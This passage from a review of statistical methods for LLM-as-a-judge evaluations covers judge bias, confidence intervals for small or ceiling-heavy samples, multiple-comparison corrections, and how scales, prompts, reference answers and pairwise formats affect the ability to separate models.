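For most pairs, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to settle the comparison, and some of the unsettled pairs might have needed only a few hundred verdicts from the other judges. GPT-6 Luna's results are harder to explain by sample size, because seven of its 14 significant results favoured the system users liked less. More verdicts would only have made those results look more certain. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may account for its poor agreement. Users can also be wrong, so the study shows that the choice of judge changes the winner, but not which judges are right. Because these were pairwise comparisons, Anand's finding that judges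 hardly disagree in that format may not hold for every set of systems and judges.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) warned in *JuStRank* that testing judges one answer at a time misses a bias for or against particular systems. One likely bias is a preference for related models, but it is easy to mismeasure, since a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separate preference from quality by keeping the candidate the same and changing the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons with a Qwen judge and 54.4% on average with judges from three other families, so the preference added 7.6 percentage points.

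Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge was comparing its own answers. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in an AlpacaEval 2 top ten. But the four families are older open-weight models, and the comparison with AlpacaEval shows only that a bias of this size could change rankings.

Excluding judges made by the competing companies would remove only part of the problem. Anand found that self-preference explained less than 5% of the system-by-judge variance. In Han and Kim's study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but scored Anthropic's systems well above users' scores, while Anthropic's Haiku scored them lower than users did.

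### What more judges can average out

Because the system-by-judge term has *K* in its denominator, averaging two judges should halve it. Anand checked this by combining judges into groups of two or three and repeating the analysis. The variance fell almost exactly as predicted. Other studies seem to contradict this, since they find that adding judges brings little new information. They use a formula for the effective number of independent judges,

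*K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine judges from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Those nine were worth about 2.2, and going from five judges to nine added only 0.2.

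The results are compatible because they measure different things. Hossain and colleagues and Kohli compared judges with correct answers, while Anand compared judges with one another. If every judge overrates the same model, the judges agree, and Anand's analysis counts the shared bias as a real difference between systems. Adding judges therefore brings the average closer to what such judges would say as a group, which may still be wrong. (The figures of 1.4 and 2.2 don't carry over directly to a comparison of two models, because errors that affect both models' answers equally cancel.)

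Anand found a gap between agreement and accuracy in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with expert ratings. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.60 to 0.71. The last few increases in judges and items did not improve the correlation.

### What papers disclose

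Readers can allow for these problems only if a paper says how it did its scoring. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, coded a random sample of about half with a language model, and found 227 that compared systems with a judge. (The text bases the rates below on these 227 papers, though a table caption says 92.)

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The judge model | 91.2% |
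| The number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| The exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 19.8% |

To check the model's coding, a person read 30 of the papers without seeing its answers and agreed with it on 88% of the entries. Agreement was nearly perfect on whether an evaluation was repeated, but the person was more lenient about what counted as naming an exact version, so the figure for exact versions is uncertain.

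Only 64% of the papers reported both the judge and the number of items, the minimum a reader needs to estimate a threshold. According to Anand, none specified which other judges its conclusion should apply to. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the margin of error should account for a judge's preferences.

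## Which confidence intervals hold up with few items and skewed scores?

When items are few or most scores are at the top of the scale, the common bootstrap confidence intervals are often too narrow, and some simple formulas do better. Many evaluators choose the bootstrap because it doesn't assume that sample averages are roughly normally distributed. The usual formula, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, does make that assumption.

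### How the percentile bootstrap works

The bootstrap uses the sample as a stand-in for all the items the test might have contained, and draws new samples from it. For the firm's six letters, the steps are:

1. List the difference between the models on each letter: 0, +1, −1, +1, +1 and 0.
2. Draw six of these differences at random with replacement, so that some letters may appear twice and others not at all.
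3. Average the six.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times, sort the averages, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

Drawing differences rather than separate scores preserves the pairing. The resulting interval runs from −0.33 to 0.83. An ordinary *t*-interval, which uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96 because there are only six letters, runs from −0.52 to 1.19.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons why the percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. Resampled averages vary slightly less than real ones, by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*), and the method does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. With normally distributed data, the percentile interval misses about 4.8% of the time on each side with 10 items, 3.6% with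 20 and 2.8% with 80. People tend to use the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones, which Hesterberg calls "backward".

### Variants of the bootstrap

The *BCa* interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resampled averages but shifts the percentiles from 2.5 and 97.5, depending on how many resampled averages fall below the observed one and how skewed the data are. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for testing language models, offers both percentile and BCa intervals and describes BCa as having better coverage, meaning that its intervals contain the true value at a rate closer to 95%.

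The *studentized* bootstrap, or bootstrap *t*, takes the difference between each resample's average and the observed average and divides it by that resample's standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace 1.96 in the usual formula. The *smooth* bootstrap adds a little random noise to every value it draws. Resampled averages vary too little, and Hesterberg's version corrects for this by using noise with a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the sample's standard deviation.

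When items come in related groups, such as several prompts built on one scenario, a *cluster* bootstrap draws whole groups. A *hierarchical* bootstrap draws groups and then draws items within each group. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared them on simulated texts by 20 people, with about 30 texts each and a true accuracy of about 90%. The cluster interval contained the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical one 94.7%. With only about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap did well and the hierarchical one was slightly too wide. (Both versions included a small correction for scores near the ceiling.)

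### What happens at a ceiling

Suppose a judge gives 5s to all 20 of a model's replies. Every bootstrap resample then consists of twenty 5s, so the interval runs from 5.0 to 5.0. This excludes any mean below 5, even though a model that scores below 5 on one reply in ten would still get twenty 5s about 12% of the time. The smooth bootstrap doesn't help because it adds no noise when *s* is zero, and neither does the studentized bootstrap, which would have to divide by zero.

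Suppose that 29 of 30 replies score 5 and one scores 3, for an average of 4.93. About 36% of resamples miss the 3, since (29/30)³⁰ is 0.36, and average exactly 5.0. That is more than 2.5%, so the upper limit is 5.0, which can't be the true average because one reply scored 3. The lower limit is 4.80. A formula for proportions, described below, allows up to 16.7% of all replies to score below 5. If those replies all scored 3, the true average could be as low as 4.67.

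Ceilings this severe occur in practice. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) compared automated scores with human ratings on a test of language models acting as ticket-machine assistants. The comparison used 14 or 15 cases per rubric, and on four rubrics 13 to 15 cases got the maximum score, even though Hendriks had deliberately included extra cases without full marks.

A ceiling also affects paired comparisons. If both models get a 5 on all 20 letters, every difference is zero and the interval has zero width, even though the models might differ on harder letters.

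### Coverage in simulations

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran the broadest test of these methods for small evaluations. Arawjo generated pass/fail scores, continuous scores between 0 and 1, and ratings from 1 to 5, with 15 to 100 items. The data included ratings crowded at either end of the scale, ratings split between the two ends, and pairs of models in which one won nearly every disagreement. Because the true values were known, Arawjo could count how often each 95% interval contained them. For paired differences, the averages over all the simulated settings were:

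| Scores | Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 88.6% |
| Pass/fail | BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 85.6% |
| Pass/fail | Smooth bootstrap | 68.4% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| Pass/fail | Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| Continuous | Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
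| Continuous | Smooth bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Continuous | Logit-*t* | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Ratings 1–5 | Percentile bootstrap | 91.3% | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Ratings 1–5 | Smooth bootstrap | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Ratings 1–5 | Normal-inverse-gamma | 95.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

On pass/fail scores, no bootstrap interval reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. BCa did worse than the plain percentile method on these scores and on small sets of ratings, contrary to its reputation. The smooth bootstrap maintained its coverage on the other two types of score, but that coverage rose above 95% with more items, so its intervals were wider than necessary. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

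That advice is well supported for pass/fail scores with very few items and less so elsewhere. Arawjo built many of the pass/fail settings to be extreme. On samples from real benchmarks, the percentile bootstrap covered the true difference 83.0% of the time with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. On ratings, its average coverage was two percentage points too low with 30 items and closer to 95% with more, though in the worst setting it was only 70%. (Arawjo had no real benchmark data for ratings.)

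Intervals can be too narrow without producing extra false positives. In a separate simulation of equally good models, the percentile bootstrap produced false positives in 2.9% of pass/fail comparisons on average and 11% in the worst setting. The low coverage came largely from cases where the models differed and the interval didn't contain the true difference.

### Which formula to use instead

Arawjo's recommendations for small tests depend on the type of score and on whether the interval is for one model or for a difference:

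| Scores | One model's average | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
| Continuous, with fixed limits | Logit-*t* | Logit-*t* |
| Ratings 1–5 | Logit-*t* | Normal-inverse-gamma |

The *Wilson interval* for a proportion works roughly as if the sample contained two extra passes and two extra failures. With *x* passes out of *n* items, it is

(*x* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)/(*n* + 3.84).

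For 20 passes out of 20, this interval runs from 84% to 100%, while the usual formula and the bootstrap would both give zero width. This interval's formula also produced the 16.7% in the ceiling example. Anglin found that adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling similarly fixes the percentile bootstrap, bringing its coverage to at least 95% for every sample size from 10 to 250 and every true pass rate tested.

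The *Bonett–Price interval* applies the same idea to paired pass/fail scores. Suppose the firm's judge gives both models the same verdict on 26 of 30 letters and passes only B on the other four. B leads by 13.3 percentage points, and the percentile bootstrap interval of 3.3 to 26.7 points excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight. The bootstrap can't reflect this because the sample contains no letter on which only A passes, so no resample can contain one.

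Bonett–Price adds one imaginary letter that only A passes and one that only B passes. The share that only B passes becomes 5/32 and the share that only A passes becomes 1/32, a difference of 4/32, or 0.125. The interval is

0.125 ± 1.96 × √((5/32 + 1/32 − 0.125²)/32) = 0.125 ± 0.144,

or −1.9 to 26.9 points. Zero is now inside, in line with the coin-toss argument. The added caution costs some power. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett–Price detected 20% of the real differences and the percentile bootstrap 26%.

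The *logit-t interval* suits continuous scores with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as the fraction of a checklist that a reply satisfies. The method converts the scale to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out the values near 0 and 1, then calculates a *t*-interval and converts it back. The interval therefore can't extend beyond the scale, and near the top it reaches further down than up. When every score is the same, Arawjo's version switches to an exact interval for proportions, because the *t*-interval would have no width.

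The *normal-inverse-gamma interval* is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with a stated starting assumption, or prior, in this case about both the average and the variance. Arawjo uses a weak prior, which counts as one extra item at the midpoint when scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For differences between two 1–5 ratings, which can run from −4 to 4, the midpoint is zero. If the two models' ratings matched on all 20 letters, the interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.13 instead of having zero width. That is more sensible, but the width comes almost entirely from the prior, so harder letters would still be needed. Arawjo prefers this method to logit-*t* for paired ratings because its intervals were about 6% narrower at nearly the same average coverage.

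All these formulas deal only with the choice of items. Arawjo warns that none of them corrects a judge's bias, which takes human labels.

### The dispute over normal approximations

The usual formula works because of the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Statisticians disagree about how many values are enough.

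Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the central limit theorem in tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations of right-or-wrong tests with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real test of 20 questions about using software tools, some intervals extended beyond 100% and others had zero width. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less often than they should. For one model's accuracy, *Position* recommends either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the two intervals are almost identical, with a lower limit of 84%.

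Miller recommends the usual formula and considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but assumes a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula works with thousands of questions but disagree with using it by default. They argue that nobody can tell beforehand whether a given test is large enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to calculate and no worse in large tests.

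Their case is convincing for pass/fail scores, although their main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals by drawing the true accuracies from the same distribution that those intervals assume. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual formula. Their case is weaker for judge ratings. In Arawjo's simulations of paired ratings, an ordinary *t*-interval covered the true difference 94.2% of the time with 15 items and 95.1% with 100. These figures are averages, and coverage was much lower in some settings, falling to 74% in the worst.

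### Where the bootstrap earns its place

Hesterberg's argument for the bootstrap concerns larger samples of skewed data. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, the *t*-interval needs about 4,800 observations to keep the miss rate on each side between 2.25% and 2.75%, close to the intended 2.5%. The percentile bootstrap needs about 2,400 and the studentized bootstrap 101. In a set of 1,664 telephone repair times, Hesterberg estimated that a *t*-interval would lie entirely below the true average 3.5% of the time.

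Judge scores can be more skewed than the exponential distribution. If 90% of replies score 5 and the rest score 3, the skewness is −2.7, compared with 2 for the exponential. Hesterberg's sample sizes don't carry over directly, however, because such scores take only two values. When two models have similar score distributions, subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes much of the skew, because positive and negative differences are about equally likely. Skew is therefore a bigger problem for an interval around one model's average than for an interval around the difference between two similarly scored models.

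The bootstrap is also convenient for statistics that have no simple formula, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are right. However, the resulting intervals can be inaccurate. Anglin found that the percentile bootstrap for F1 rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 texts, a tenth of them true cases. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) reports that for some statistics, resampling the test problems gave intervals that never contained the true value in the worst simulated settings.

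Hesterberg suggests that students calculate both a percentile interval and a *t*-interval, and trust them if they are similar. This check is useful with a few hundred varied scores. It fails when scores cluster at the top of the scale, because both intervals can shrink to zero width and still match.

### Overlapping intervals

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Charts often show a separate interval for each model, and readers take overlap to mean that the models are equally good, which Arawjo lists among the common mistakes in reading evaluation results. Suppose both models' mean scores have the same standard error. Their 95% intervals overlap unless the gap between the means exceeds 3.92 (2 × 1.96) standard errors. But if the models' scores on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the means also has that standard error,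 so a gap of 1.96 standard errors is already significant.

Suppose models A and B average 4.10 and 4.26 on the same 200 letters, each with a standard deviation of 1.0, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. A's interval runs from 3.96 to 4.24 and B's from 4.12 to 4.40, so they overlap substantially. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.30, which excludes zero. A chart that compares models should therefore show the intervals for the differences.

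### Correcting for many comparisons

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, show how a single significant result can emerge from many comparisons. They trained four models on Arabic poetry, proverbs and cultural knowledge, and measured the change in accuracy on multiple-choice tests of 150 to 198 items. Four sets of training data and three tests gave twelve average effects, not counting those of a control condition. Only one interval excluded zero, for a gain of 2.33 points from training on poetry (0.39 to 4.28, p = 0.021). If the training had no effect and the twelve results were independent, at least one would be significant 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction described earlier would require a p-value below 0.05/12, or 0.004. The gain may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with new items.

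For intervals, Arawjo recommends the *Šidák correction*, which sets the error rate of each of *m* comparisons at 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*). With 45 comparisons that is 0.00114, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00111, so the two are practically interchangeable. (Arawjo's Šidák intervals were 2% to 9% narrower than the Bonferroni ones, which is more than such a small difference can explain.)

For p-values, *step-down* methods gain a little power by relaxing the threshold after each significant result. *Shaffer's procedure* also uses the fact that some combinations of equal and unequal pairs are impossible. With three models, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3. If it is, two of the models differ, so the third can't equal both, and at most one of the remaining pairs can be equal. Both remaining pairs can then each be tested at 0.05.

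The *Romano–Wolf procedure* resamples the items for all the models at once to estimate how large the largest difference between models is likely to be by chance. This accounts for the correlation between comparisons that share models and items. Arawjo recommends it for tests with at least 30 items, and Shaffer's procedure for smaller tests or when any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. On real pass/fail data with 10 items, Romano–Wolf gave at least one false positive in 7.8% of simulated tests.

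Using a correction for multiple comparisons matters much more than which one is used. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings, tests separated the best model from all the others 38.2% of the time with Bonferroni and 40.5% with either Shaffer or Romano–Wolf.

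## Can a different scale, prompt or question format separate models better?

A better interval describes the uncertainty in a set of scores more accurately, but it doesn't change the scores. The firm with the letters could also change how the judge scores, by giving it a finer scale, a stricter prompt, a reference reply to compare with, or two replies at a time. Some of these changes make real differences between models easier to detect, while others only spread the scores out.

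### The test a change has to pass

As with compressed scores, a new scale, prompt or question format helps only if it raises the ratio of the gap between the models to the standard deviation (SD) of the per-item differences. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the SD is 0.5, so the firm needs 196 letters. If a new prompt doubles both, the firm still needs 196. If it doubles the gap but raises the SD only to 0.7, the firm needs 96.

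The firm can check this before the real test by taking two models whose order it already knows, scoring the same answers both ways, and comparing the ratios. It should use different letters in the real test, because if it tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the largest gap, part of that gap is probably luck on the trial letters.

Few studies report this ratio. Most measure how far scores move, how closely they match human scores, or how often the better of two answers gets the higher score. Each of these measures can improve without making models easier to tell apart.

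### The same answers on thirteen scales

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen numerical ranges, including ordinary ones such as 0 to 5 and odd ones such as −3.7 to 8.9. They converted every score to a 0–100 scale and used the 0–5 results as the baseline. On the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the baseline by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20, though some would have changed on a second run with the same range. Scores changed more on tasks that require judging quality, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

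The largest shifts came from ranges that end just above a familiar number. Given a range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On the 0–5 scale, it gave 78.9% of them a 5. A range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused only a small shift, because 2.0 is almost its maximum.

With the 6.2–7.2 range, stating in the prompt that a fully correct or excellent answer earns the maximum cut the share of large shifts on mathematics problems from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where quality is harder to define, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

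These results are a good reason never to compare scores from two different scales. They are much weaker evidence about which scale to use, because a shift that affects both models being compared equally cancels out. Kim and colleagues also tested how well judges told right answers from wrong ones, and the stability of a judge's scores was a poor guide to this. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 88.0% of Gemma 3 4B's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 51.6% for the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet the smaller judge scored a right answer above a wrong one almost as often as the larger one did (87.5% and 87.9%, counting ties as half).

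### Coarse or fine scales

Two studies seem to disagree about which scale is best. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six LLM judges to score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average judge score with an intraclass correlation that falls if the two sets of scores differ in either level or order. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

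Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did better. In their ratings of sentiment and toxicity, converted to a 1–7 scale, the average error per sentence was:

| Scale given to the judge | Average error |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.43 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.44 |
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.58 |

Rounding probably explains much of this pattern. The human reference was an average of 10 to 15 ratings, so it could be 4.6, but a judge on the 1–7 scale had to choose 4 or 5. If a judge's errors are roughly normal, rounding to whole numbers alone would raise an average error of 0.43 to about 0.49, close to the observed 0.51. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their coarse scale did not force judges to round.

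The scale from −3 to 3 has as many steps as the one from 1 to 7, so the number of steps can't explain its extra error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treat zero as "neutral", although a sentence with no toxicity should score −3. More detailed prompts reduced the problem.

The human raters may partly explain the weak result for 0–10. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), while the six women agreed about equally on both. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–10 best for MT-Bench answers and 0–100 best for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had only 25 items, so these exceptions are weak evidence for any particular choice. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to, because 0–100 did well in both and Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested neither 0–5 nor 0–10.

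A finer scale could still help by breaking ties. All twelve judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested tied less often on a 10-point scale than on a 5-point one. The table applies the earlier calculation for tie-prone judges to both scales, counting only which answer scores higher. The last two columns show the number of items each judge would need, as a multiple of the number GPT-4 would need.

| Judge | Ties, 5-point | Ties, 10-point | Items, 5-point | Items, 10-point |
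|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 3.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Selene-1 70B | 43.8% | 34.0% | 2.9 times | 3.0 times |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4% | 27.9% | 7.4 times | 9.5 times |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | about 400 times | about 1,150 times |

The 10-point scale reduced the required number of items only for the Llama judge. For the other eleven judges the number rose, sometimes very slightly. The scale replaced many ties with verdicts, but so many of the new verdicts were wrong that they added more noise than information. A comparison of average scores would also use the size of each difference, so it might show a better result for the 10-point scale.

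Very fine scales don't reliably reduce ties, because a judge may still keep to a few familiar numbers. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of tied pairs fell from 35% to 24% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o.

### Detailed prompts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also gave their yes/no judges three prompts of increasing length. The shortest stated the task, and the longest added rules, a step-by-step procedure and 14 worked examples. Leniency (the share of a judge's errors that pass a wrong answer) fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, and nine of the ten models became stricter. One rule in the longest prompt was to fail an answer for a single critical error, even if its final result looked plausible, so the change may come from that rule more than from the amount of detail.

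The stricter prompt barely changed accuracy, which limits how much it can improve a comparison between models. An average judge makes 21 errors on the 600 answers. The table assumes that this number is the same with either prompt and that only the type of error changes. It gives the resulting *J*, the factor by which the judge's errors shrink the gap between two models.

| Share of answers that are right | *J*, shortest prompt | *J*, longest prompt |
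|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The stricter prompt helps when most answers are right, because the few wrong ones then matter more, and hurts slightly when most are wrong. When right and wrong answers are equally common, it doesn't change *J*. The reported accuracy is then closer to the truth, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers nearly cancel out, but models are no easier to separate.

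A more detailed prompt improved the toxicity ratings more than the sentiment ratings. The average error for toxicity fell from 0.68 to 0.50 points on the 1–7 scale, while for sentiment it fell only from 0.39 to 0.36. People also disagreed more about toxicity, so explaining the scale in the prompt probably clears up more ambiguity for those ratings.

### Telling a judge to be harsh

A much cheaper change is to tell the judge to be tough. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a small trial of this on 400 observations from a sentiment-analysis task. GPT-OSS 120B scored the explanations of four models on nine criteria. The ordinary prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, and the harsh version added three lines, one of which told the judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator". Averaged over the nine criteria, the scores were:

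| Model scored | Ordinary prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.55 | 4.30 |
| Command A | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.52 | 4.34 |

Every average fell and the scores spread out more, which Overton considers a success. But the significance tests compare the two prompts and don't test for differences between the models. Command A was the best of the four at the underlying task, and Overton included Gemma as a weak model for contrast. The gap between them grew from 0.02 to 0.04 points, which is still tiny.

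The largest change in the ranking, GPT-OSS's drop to last place, looks like an error in the judging. It came from one criterion, coherence, on which GPT-OSS's average fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while no other model's fell by more than 0.53. GPT-OSS was also the judge, so the harsh prompt seems to have changed how it scored its own writing. On relevance, every model had averaged 5.00 and the harsh prompt lowered only one average, to 4.99, so asking for severity doesn't help much if the judge finds nothing to mark down.

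### Showing the judge a correct answer

Giving the judge a reference answer has a much larger effect. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, it widened the score gap between right and wrong answers from 1.59 points to 3.30. The share of right answers that got a 4 or 5 rose from 73.3% to 97.5%.

Doubling the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers reduces the number of items needed by less than three-quarters, because it also makes each model's own scores vary more. Suppose model A is right on 50% of items and model B on 60%, and scores within each group (right or wrong) have an SD of 1. If the models answer separate sets of items, the comparison takes about 1,000 items per model without a reference and about 530 with one. If the reference also makes scores within each group more consistent, the number falls further, towards the 384 that a perfect judge would need.

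The experiment probably overstates the benefit for real answers. Its four judges were small open-weight models, which have the most to gain from help. They scored the benchmark's own right and wrong options, so a right answer could match the reference word for word. A model's answer usually phrases the same point differently and might be only partly right.

A reference answer also helps only with the differences it describes. If both models answer correctly but one explains its answer better, a judge that checks for correctness may give both a 5, which makes the ceiling effect worse. For the firm's letters, a reference reply could state which refund the customer is owed, but it would help less in judging politeness, because many different replies could be equally polite.

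### Using the probabilities of all the scores

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still lean towards one of them. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or number. Normally the judge reports either the most likely score or one drawn at random. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can instead average over all of them:

score = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + 3 × *P*(3) + 4 × *P*(4) + 5 × *P*(5).

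Suppose the judge has these probabilities for two replies to the same letter:

| | *P*(3) | *P*(4) | *P*(5) | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply from A | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.35 |
| Reply from B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 5 | 4.65 |

If the judge reports its most likely score, both replies get a 5 and the letter counts as a tie. Weighting each score by its probability gives A an average of 0.45 + 1.40 + 2.50 = 4.35 and B an average of 0.15 + 1.00 + 3.50 = 4.65, so B leads by 0.30. Running the judge many times with its normal randomness and averaging the scores would give the same two numbers, but using the probabilities takes only one call.

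Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of answers with a known human preference. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons across judges, formats and types of question. When judges scored one RewardBench answer at a time without written reasoning, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Nearly all of that gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the average score favored the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 percentage points of the observed 4.0.

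If the evaluator only counts which answer scores higher, averaging would reduce the number of items needed by about 4% with GPT-4o and 12% with Llama, by the same calculation as for the 10-point scale. Averaging should help most when nearly every answer gets the same most likely score, as in the earlier example of rounding.

The method fails with some judges. Girrbach and colleagues had judges score answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one by GPT-5-mini. Averaging raised the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, did not follow the prompt and gave no usable probabilities. An evaluator should test the method on known answers before adopting it.

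For such judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations. With the probe, Qwen3 14B reached a correlation of 0.46 at best, slightly higher than with its ordinary scores. A probe needs training data, and it works only with open-weight judges because it requires access to the model's internals. Girrbach and colleagues also asked judges whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, but most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

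Averaging also helps less when the judge's written reasoning already points to one score. With current reasoning models, the nearest substitute is to average the scores from a few complete runs, since the reasoning can differ between runs.

### A benchmark's own template

Anand tested a change to the whole scoring procedure, replacing the study's general rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The comparison below uses the 38 systems, 33 questions and 8 judges common to both versions.

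| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own template |
|---|---|---|
| Share of score variance due to systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Reliability, one judge and 30 items | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Judges needed for 0.8, with 30 items | 18 | 3 |
| Smallest significant difference, 0–5 scale | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The threshold in the last row falls by only 8%, but the published figures imply that the standard deviation (SD) between systems grew by about 40%, from 0.21 to 0.30 points. Measured in SDs, the threshold fell from 2.9 to 1.9. The change passes the test because the gaps between systems widened while the noise shrank slightly.

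With unlimited items, the reliability of a single judge would level off at 0.623 with the general rubric and at 0.798 with the template. One judge using the template reaches 0.75 with 77 items but cannot reach 0.8, however many items it scores. Anand changed the template, the scale and the references together, so the experiment does not show which change raised the reliability. The reference answers are a strong candidate, given their effect elsewhere.

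### Asking which answer is better

Pairwise judging changed the results most. Anand had four judges compare each of twelve systems with the same baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items, with the answers shown in both orders. The reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited items rose to 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000, from the eleven systems with complete data). Without the 2023 models, it was still 0.954 to 0.974. In a pair, the judge can use the other answer as a standard, whereas its standards can drift when it scores one answer alone.

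This reliability figure overstates how well pairwise judging avoids the single-judge problem. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10% to 87%, and judges easily agree about gaps that large. Anand's variance for the judges' preferences, 0.0011, corresponds to an SD of 3.3 percentage points. That is small compared with the 28-point SD between these systems, but large compared with the gains that papers report.

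The thresholds for a significant difference in win rate make this clear:

| Items | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.1 points | |
| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 10.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 9.8 points | 7.1 points |

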